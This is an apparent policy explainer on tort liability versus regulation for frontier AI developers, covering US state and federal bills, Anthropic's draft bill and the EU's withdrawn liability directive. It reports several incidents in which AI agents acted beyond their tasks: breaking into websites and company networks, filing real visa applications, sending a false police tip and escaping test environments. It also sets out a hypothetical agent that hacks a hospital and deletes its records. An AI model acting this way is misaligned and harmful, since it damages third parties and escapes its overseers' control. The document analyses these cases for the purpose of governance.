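A large developer can pay almost any ordinary court judgment, which is another reason to rely on liability for everyday harm. Damages from a catastrophe could exceed what the developer can pay, which is a reason for rules. The developer worth $1 trillion in the earlier example had no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a precaution against a $5 trillion disaster, but a rule could require it to.

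Safety rules are useful because developers may escape lawsuits over both small, widespread losses and catastrophes. If an AI system helps a criminal steal $20 from each of 100,000 people, few will sue, and most will never learn that the criminal used AI. After a catastrophe, many people would want to sue but might not be able to prove which model helped the attacker. A regulator can check a developer's safeguards without waiting for a victim to come forward.

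Lawsuits are usually cheaper than regulation because they cost nothing until somebody is harmed, whereas a regulator needs staff every year. Inspecting every business that uses a chatbot would take an enormous agency, but there are only a few frontier developers. Suppose supervising them cost $100 million a year. The expected harm from the model that could cause the $5 trillion disaster is $5 billion, so supervision would be worth its cost if it reduced that harm by at least a fiftieth.

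Together, these considerations favour lawsuits for most everyday harm and rules for catastrophes. Shavell thinks American law already roughly follows this pattern, with little regulation of ordinary accidents and much more regulation of serious hazards to health and the environment.

### Combining rules and lawsuits

A government can use both lawsuits and safety rules. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers don't always pay for the harm they cause.

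Suppose two developers can each do basic testing for $10 million or extensive testing for $40 million. The expected harm from the safer developer's model is $30 million with no testing, $12 million with basic testing and $10 million with extensive testing. For the riskier developer, the figures are $200 million, $100 million and $20 million. The regulator can't tell which developer is which, so it has to apply the same rule to both. Victims recover half their losses on average. The table shows the cost of testing plus the remaining harm, in millions of dollars.

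| Policy | Safer developer | Riskier developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | 30 (no testing) | 60 (extensive) | 90 |
| Rule requiring basic testing, no lawsuits | 22 (basic) | 110 (basic) | 132 |
| Rule requiring extensive testing, no lawsuits | 50 (extensive) | 60 (extensive) | 110 |
| Rule requiring basic testing, plus lawsuits | 22 (basic) | 60 (extensive) | **82** |

With lawsuits alone, the safer of two developers skips testing because it bears only half of the harm. A rule requiring testing fixes this but holds both developers to the same standard. When the government uses both, the rule sets a minimum and the threat of lawsuits leads the riskier developer to test more than the rule requires.

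The right minimum depends on how well lawsuits work. If victims recovered only a tenth of their losses, the riskier developer would stop at basic testing, and the total would rise to $132 million. The regulator would then do better to require extensive testing from both developers. Lawsuits can recover only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe, which is an argument for stricter rules on the precautions that prevent one.

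### Weil and the case for regulation

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (May 2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law as a stopgap until Congress regulates frontier AI and a useful addition afterwards. A court can judge each case on its facts, while a regulator has to keep rewriting its rules as the technology changes. Companies may also find it harder to influence many courts in 50 states than a single agency. But the three writers would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

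Some of their reasons match Shavell's. They add that courts may take years to develop clear rules, partly because most claims settle before judgment. They also worry that the developers most eager to release a model will be those that underestimate its risk. Suppose five developers could each release a similar system, earning $80 million and causing $100 million of harm. The developers estimate the harm at $70 million, $90 million, $100 million, $110 million and $130 million, so their average estimate is correct. Even if the law made each developer pay for all the harm, the one with the lowest estimate would release its system.

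In a reply that August, Weil argued that a legislature could solve the problem of slow courts by writing the liability rules into a statute, because developers respond to what they expect to pay, not just to past awards. It could address overconfidence by requiring developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that a more cautious insurer would also have to approve the risk. The insurance proposal is weaker, because insurers offer frontier developers far too little cover for a catastrophe and may not understand the risk any better than the developers do.

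Weil objects to regulation mainly because agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies training them. A regulator has to decide how strict to be before a model is released, while a jury can learn from how it failed. Some rules will therefore be too strict and others too lax. A few will clearly be worth having, but Weil thinks developers would follow those anyway if they expected to pay for the harm they caused.

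That last argument works only if developers expect to pay, and they don't expect to pay for the worst disasters. Weil proposes combining strict liability with punitive damages for near misses, which American courts don't currently award. Both sides therefore need legislation to change the existing law.

Weil also argues that no set of rules could guarantee the safety of arbitrarily capable AI, short of a ban on building it. He is right that a rule can't require a technique nobody has invented, but a rule can be worthwhile without guaranteeing safety. For example, requiring developers to protect their models from theft would remove some of the danger even if the models remained unpredictable.

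Weil accepts that lawsuits leave gaps. Victims of political disinformation usually have no injury a court can compensate. A developer may be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers, no matter how much it would owe for a theft, so he would consider security rules together with direct government help. A foreign developer may also ignore an American judgment, though it might ignore an American regulator too.

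Ramakrishnan has since argued more strongly for regulation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, because society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models and liability can discourage them from looking. He wants a government body or neutral experts to have the power to investigate developers.

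Abraham and Sharkey emphasise that courts can act before regulators do. The ruling in Megan Garcia's chatbot case supports their point, since it came four months before California's governor signed the state's frontier AI law. But because she settled, the case never established how careful a chatbot developer has to be.

### The Trump administration's approach

The Trump administration also prefers liability to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would be more effective. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

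The administration's position resembles Weil's, but Weil wants legislatures to make liability stricter, while the administration is relying on current law, under which a company like Hugging Face would struggle to recover its losses. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do.

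Even so, the administration has started making demands. In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first case came within days, when Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice version of the site failed to load. On 9 October the task force announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm.

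The task force described disclosure as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalty for refusing (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It held its first formal meeting on 15 October and did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is designing a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

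Its position on outside audits is softer. The audits come from the voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September, and a working group under Clayton is following up on the accord. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

A court can't fine a developer for ignoring the task force unless some law requires what the task force demands. The government can still use its contracts to pressure a developer, as it did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But this pressure is unpredictable and works best on companies that sell a lot to the government.

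### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have turned some of the developers' promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The laws require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois will also require the annual outside audits described earlier.

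None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Mandatory transparency also makes promises enforceable, since a California developer that breaks its own safety plan breaks the law. But a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less, and an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its plan won't correct a weak one.

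California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states define such incidents narrowly, however. In California, one of these things must have happened:

- Somebody gained access to a model's weights, or changed or stole them, and this led to death or injury.
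- The developer lost control of a model, and this led to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk caused harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- A model deceived its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

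GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta (2026) judge in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout by an AI agent has clearly met it. The laws therefore don't reliably produce reports of near misses, which could warn regulators of a larger accident and which Weil's punitive damages depend on.

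The deadlines also start only when a developer discovers the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic didn't notice until late September, and told the police in early October. Even a 72-hour deadline would have saved little time, because most of the delay came before the discovery. Developers also need a duty to monitor their agents, because a short deadline alone gives them a reason not to look for incidents.

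### Fines and the incentive to report

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic, with annualised revenue of $47 billion, takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion.

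A fine of $1 million is also small compared with what a developer can save by staying silent. Suppose reporting an incident would lead to lawsuits costing $20 million, while a developer that hides it has a 30% chance of being exposed and facing the same lawsuits plus a fine. With a $1 million fine, hiding the incident would cost $6.3 million on average. The fine would have to exceed about $47 million before reporting became cheaper. A developer that cares about its reputation may still report, especially if it expects someone else to reveal the incident.

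Developers have been slow to report incidents even when they did so voluntarily. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, waited a month, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google took nearly two months to tell the public and did so only after a newspaper asked for comment.

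Europe's larger fines don't help if the law doesn't cover an incident. Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack insufficient and opened an investigation. But the hack arguably fell outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

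### Using disclosure in court

The California and New York laws leave enforcement to public officials, so a victim can't sue just because a developer missed a reporting deadline. But victims can still sue for negligence, and these laws may give them better evidence.

Suppose the developer in the hospital example had published a plan promising to test every model's hacking ability, then released this one without testing it. The patient could use the plan as evidence that the developer itself considered the testing necessary. If this raised the chance of proving breach from 70% to 95%, and each of the patient's other chances stayed at 70%, the overall chance of winning would rise from 24% to 33%. The patient would still have to prove that testing would have prevented the attack.

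Incident reports can help show that a developer knew about a danger. A developer that reported in March that its agents had escaped from a test could hardly claim in July that another escape was unforeseeable. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts also often treat breaking a safety law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A late report probably wouldn't help the victim of the incident it describes, since it came after the harm, but it could help the victim of a later incident, who might argue that prompt reporting would have led the developer to fix the fault.

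Voluntary standards can have a similar effect. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, can already influence what a court considers reasonable. In October the institute and two security agencies published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It recommends keeping tamper-resistant logs, preserving evidence and investigating root causes. Developers don't have to follow the guidance, but if one doesn't, a claimant could question that choice before a jury.

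Employees may know things that never appeared in a report. California forbids large developers from punishing staff who manage serious risks if they disclose a substantial danger, and requires these developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. Evidence from employees could help LASST show what OpenAI's staff knew about the earlier escapes.

Claimants can use such evidence, which also discourages developers from writing down faults. Haykel hopes safe harbours would solve this problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could instead require developers to document risks, or treat good documentation as evidence of care.

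The White House task force has recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that report cyber incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That would reduce the risk of official penalties, but victims could still sue the company.

Aviation has a more precise solution. After a plane crash, people suing for damages can use the National Transportation Safety Board's factual reports, but not its conclusions about the cause. A similar rule for AI could keep an investigator's opinion about why an agent escaped out of court, while still letting victims see the logs of what it did.

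## Which way would the proposed laws push?

California nearly adopted a much stronger law than the disclosure law it has now. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to assess whether such a model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, put reasonable safeguards in place and hire outside auditors. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If it broke these rules and harm followed, the attorney general could have sued for damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that took $200 million of computing, the maximum would have been $20 million the first time and $60 million after that.

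Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, not on how people used them. He argued that a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous, while a large one might only be doing routine work. His first point holds for any size threshold, because a developer just below it gets no new reason to be careful. His second is less convincing, because a large model that answers customers' questions could later help a hacker.

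Weil and Arnold also criticise this kind of law, but because they want stricter liability. They want developers to pay whenever their systems cause a catastrophe, whether or not an attorney general can prove that a safety plan was inadequate. Otherwise, they argue, a developer has reason to focus on satisfying the attorney general instead of making its model safe. After SB 1047 was vetoed, states instead moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly because the bill had been so controversial, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Most of the new liability proposals are in Congress.

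### Making developers pay

Four federal proposals, none of which is law, would make it easier to hold developers liable. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

| Proposal | Who is liable, and to whom | Standard | Limited to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and sometimes deployers, to people their products harm | Mainly a defective product | Harm caused by the product | In the Senate since September 2025 |
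| CLAIM Act | Developers, to third parties | Easier to sue than now | Harm by AI agents | House draft |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and users, to hacking victims, plus criminal penalties | Recklessness | Hacking | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act, liability clause | Developers, to third parties | Responsibility for what the model does | Unintended actions | House draft |

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. Parents can already sue the maker of a defective toy car, and Hawley compares an AI system to such a car in his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The bill would settle whether AI is a product. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists four grounds for suing a developer: a defective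 design, a failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, and strict liability. To prove a design defect, a claimant would have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause.

Under the bill, developers would also probably lose the argument that Section 230 protects them, and courts couldn't enforce terms of use that waive a customer's rights or unreasonably limit liability. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the product without permission or intentionally misused it. Otherwise it could ask the court to dismiss it from the case, as long as the developer was available and solvent. This would put the cost on the company best able to change the model, but it would give deployers less reason to supervise their agents.

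The AI LEAD Act would also apply to harm that happened before Congress passed it, as long as the victim sued afterwards. This would compensate more people but do little for safety, because developers can't change the precautions they took in the past. Applying the law retroactively could deter carelessness only by making developers expect more retroactive laws.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft CLAIM Act in October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would clarify developers' liability for harm by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. Market pressure protects third parties least, so this is a sensible place to strengthen the law. The act's effect would depend on what claimants still had to prove. In the earlier negligence example, a claimant had a 70% chance of proving each of four parts and won 24% of the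 time. A law that settled only that developers owe third parties a duty of care would raise that to 34%, while strict liability would help claimants much more.

Hawley's other bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Before the bill was introduced, Roll Call reported that Hawley said developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness ordinarily means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. That is harder to prove than negligence but easier to prove than intent, which current hacking law requires and an AI agent can't supply.

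Criminal penalties can deter people when damages don't. An executive facing prison can't pass the sentence on to shareholders or an insurer, and the threat works even if the company is too poor to pay its victims. But a rule based on what a developer knew gives its staff a reason not to find out. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that criminal law has a place but that the need to prove intent could limit its use. He urged them to make developers strictly liable instead.

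The SAFE AI Act comes closer to Ohm's advice. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft on 2 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), most of it would regulate developers directly, but one clause would hold them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If courts didn't require proof of carelessness, this would resemble the strict liability Weil proposes. Courts would still have to decide whose intention matters when, for example, a criminal tells an AI agent to attack somebody, since the user intended the attack but the developer didn't.

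### An agent damages a hospital

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to compare the prices of medical supplies. The agent can't open one supplier's price list, so it looks for another way in. It breaks into the computer network of a hospital that buys from the same supplier and deletes part of the hospital's records system. Nobody told it to do this, and its developer had used the same tests and safeguards as rival developers.

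Under today's law, the hospital would probably sue the developer for negligence. Because its records were deleted, it has a better claim to property damage than a hospital that lost only income. The tugboat case established that following industry practice isn't a complete defence, but the hospital would have to persuade a jury that the whole industry was careless. Ramakrishnan proposes making this easier by letting a claimant reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something closely resembling a crime. Courts could adopt this rule without waiting for Congress.

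Three of the federal proposals would treat the case quite differently:

- **AI LEAD Act:** the hospital's side could argue that the agent's design was defective because a feasible monitoring system would have stopped the break-in. One difficulty is that the bill provides for lawsuits by individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. The hospital might need a state attorney general to sue, while a patient injured by the disruption could sue directly.
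- **Hawley–Murphy bill:** the hospital would probably lose, because a developer that followed industry practice usually isn't reckless. It would have a much better case if the developer's own tests had shown agents breaking into other systems and the developer had released this one anyway.
- **SAFE AI Act:** the hospital would probably win by proving that the agent caused the damage. Industry practice wouldn't matter if the clause imposes strict liability.

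How a law affects the developer's behaviour depends on whether a precaution would save it money. Suppose the developer's agents do $50 million of damage to outsiders each year. A monitoring system that no rival uses would cost $20 million a year and cut the damage to $25 million, so it is worth having. The table assumes that victims have some way to sue and that, once the developer installs the system, nobody can show that it was careless or that a better design was feasible.

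| Law | Expected payment without monitoring | Expected payment with monitoring | Saving | Installs it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if claimants win one case in ten | $5m | 0 | $5m | No |
| AI LEAD Act design claim, if they win half | $25m | 0 | $25m | Yes |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| SAFE AI Act, if they always win | $50m | $25m | $25m | Yes |

The AI LEAD Act and the SAFE AI Act give the developer the same reason to install this system, but the result is less certain under the AI LEAD Act. If claimants won only a third of their design claims, the developer would save about $17 million by installing the system and would choose not to. The SAFE AI Act would also leave the developer paying for the remaining $25 million of damage, which would give it a reason to invent a better safeguard or offer the agent to fewer customers.

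The difference could be smaller in practice. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computer systems while comparing prices looks like a malfunctioning product, even if it was well monitored. If courts inferred a defect from the break-in itself, the AI LEAD Act would work much more like strict liability.

### Putting a regulator in charge

The SAFE AI Act has two main rivals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes the earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, and a draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress.

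| Proposal | Who tests models | When the government can stop a model | State frontier-safety laws | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | If it finds the model unacceptably dangerous | Stronger ones survive | House draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent auditors | Until it approves release | Stronger ones survive | Introduced in the Senate |
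| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent auditors | If it finds the model dangerous | Stronger ones survive | House proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed independent auditors | During an imminent catastrophic risk | Overridden on reporting and audits | Introduced in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | Self-certified evaluators | With a court order, during an imminent risk | Overridden | Anthropic promised changes in October |

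Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills. Under it, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet government standards. The MONITOR Act amounts to a licensing system, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

A licence would remove much of the pressure to race, because a developer that skipped required safety tests couldn't release its model. Fines would reduce that pressure much less. In the earlier example of two developers, a fine had to exceed $8 billion to deter one of them from skipping the tests. The July FRONTIER Act would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation would have to continue for almost 22 years before the penalties could total that much.

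A daily fine deters concealment better. In the earlier example, a developer would report an incident only if the fine for hiding it exceeded about $47 million. At $1 million a day, a single violation would reach that amount in 47 days. Penalties under state laws total much less, between $1 million and $3 million, a contrast the privacy association IAPP drew with an earlier draft that had the same daily fine. The July bill also counted any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which California officials said fell below their state's threshold.

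The July bill would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying. At the revenue given earlier, Anthropic takes in about $129 million a day, so it could have afforded the fine for a single violation. The threat is more serious because wilful violations would also have been crimes, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

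Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), auditors would have asked whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model could have passed this test even if its developer had skipped a precaution worth taking. The earlier model, with a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, has an expected loss of $5 billion. If its benefits were worth $8 billion, it would pass even without the $2 billion precaution that would have prevented $2.5 billion of expected harm. Hand's formula instead compares the cost of each precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. The bill's test has one advantage over ordinary negligence, because it could stop a model that was too dangerous to release however carefully its developer had built it.

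Waiting for a regulator's approval is expensive even when a model is safe. If a new model would earn $500 million a month, a three-month wait would delay $1.5 billion of revenue, and the developer would never recover some of it because customers would move on to newer models. The public would also wait for whatever benefits the model brings. A fast, predictable review would cost much less, but the Commerce Department would need enough experts to carry it out.

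The SAFE AI Act goes further than the other bills by letting the government limit how quickly a developer's capabilities grow. Developers wouldn't have to agree on a slowdown among themselves, so they would avoid most of the antitrust risk described earlier. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it this month, they would start in June 2028. Developers would probably have released several more generations of models by then. Only the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

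Some outside checking may come sooner. The White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. A statute would make such a demand easier to enforce and harder for a later administration to drop.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's confidential draft AI safety bill became public in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

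The hospital case would fall well below this threshold. The word "imminent" could matter even more than the threshold, because the worst risks may also be unlikely. A court might not consider a 0.1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster imminent, even though the expected loss is $5 billion. The government would then be unable to act on the model until the danger was more obvious.

According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. It would also let evaluators certify themselves and bar the Commerce Department from setting standards for them. These rules would be weaker than California's law on private auditors, which at least lets the state choose them. The July FRONTIER Act would have required each auditor to prove its independence and let the government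 revoke its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available, an omission that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised.

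Anthropic has good reason to want protection from arbitrary government decisions, since a judge found in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it. But a bill can protect developers without making an urgent danger so hard to stop. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order before any hearing, and the order would expire after 45 days. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to a court afterwards. That seems a better balance when a model could do enormous damage within days.

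Hashim acknowledges that some parts of the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, including the rules on security and on AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

### Whether state law survives

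Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. AI developers have an understandable interest in this because they usually sell the same model in every state, which makes conflicting rules expensive. The strictest state can also end up setting a standard for people who never elected its legislators. But when Congress does nothing, states may be the only governments adding any incentive for safety. The strictest state's rule can also make a model safer for everyone.

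The first attempts would have removed state rules without putting much in their place. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how Republican senators tried in 2025 to make states accept a ten-year moratorium on regulating AI in return for broadband funding. The Senate voted 99–1 to drop the moratorium. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to discourage state AI laws by withholding federal funds, and Sen. Murphy's office announced a bill to repeal the order.

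In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed the draft Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and, in exchange, required large developers to publish safety plans, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's fines would have been larger than those in the state laws. Critics objected that states couldn't respond if the federal rules proved too weak. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption would do more harm than its other provisions would do good.

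Most American accident law is state law, so it matters a great deal whether preemption reaches it. Suppose a state negligence rule makes a developer bear 24% of the harm it causes. If Congress overrode that rule without replacing it, the developer's share would fall to zero. The June draft avoided this by exempting state laws of "general applicability", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Under that draft, the hospital could still have sued for negligence.

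The June draft might have overridden a state law written specifically for AI developers, because a developer could have argued that such a law regulates the development of AI. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model state bill of this kind, which would make developers strictly liable when their most powerful systems cause a catastrophe. The July FRONTIER Act was less likely to override such a law, because it overrode only new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The narrower wording helped persuade Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, to endorse the July bill, according to Capitol Releases.

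In the autumn, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes but would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On 16 September, a group of safety and consumer organisations asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards that states could strengthen, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Anthropic's draft went furthest in one respect, because it would have stopped state courts, as well as legislatures, from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

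By December the main House and Senate bills had moved in the opposite direction. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". A federal minimum can only add to a developer's incentives, but the developer still has to follow several sets of rules. The sponsors may have to give up part of this approach to win Republican votes. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

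### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. Victims would still have had to prove fault, usually carelessness. But courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for hiring. In many cases, courts would also have presumed a link between a company's fault and what its system did.

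Suppose a company skips a required check for bias in its hiring software, and the software rejects a qualified applicant. The applicant would have had to prove that the company skipped the check, that skipping it was reasonably likely to have influenced the software, and that the rejection caused a loss. The court would then have presumed that the missing check led to the rejection, unless the company proved otherwise. Without this presumption, the applicant might have to explain exactly how the software reached its decision.

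The directive would have covered losses that the new product liability rules leave out, including discrimination, and companies as well as individuals could have used it. It might not have helped the hospital, though. The hospital could easily show that the agent deleted its records, but it would still have had to prove that a developer following industry practice was at fault.

In February 2025 the Commission said it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify European law and make the bloc more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

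The break-ins by AI agents revived the argument. On 22 October 2026 Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists in the European Parliament, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new law that also covers AI testing and development. Sam Altman has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

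*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has also said repeatedly that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Act can require precautions and fine developers, but fines don't compensate victims, such as a hospital that has to replace its computers. The opponents' better argument is that the revised product liability rules are only just starting to apply, so the Commission could wait to see how well they work.

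However, waiting won't help with break-ins like those that restarted the debate, because the new rules would have done little for the victims. Reviving the old directive would let companies sue, but they would have to prove fault. Van Sparrentak's proposal would cover models that escape during testing and give developers more reason to secure their test environments.
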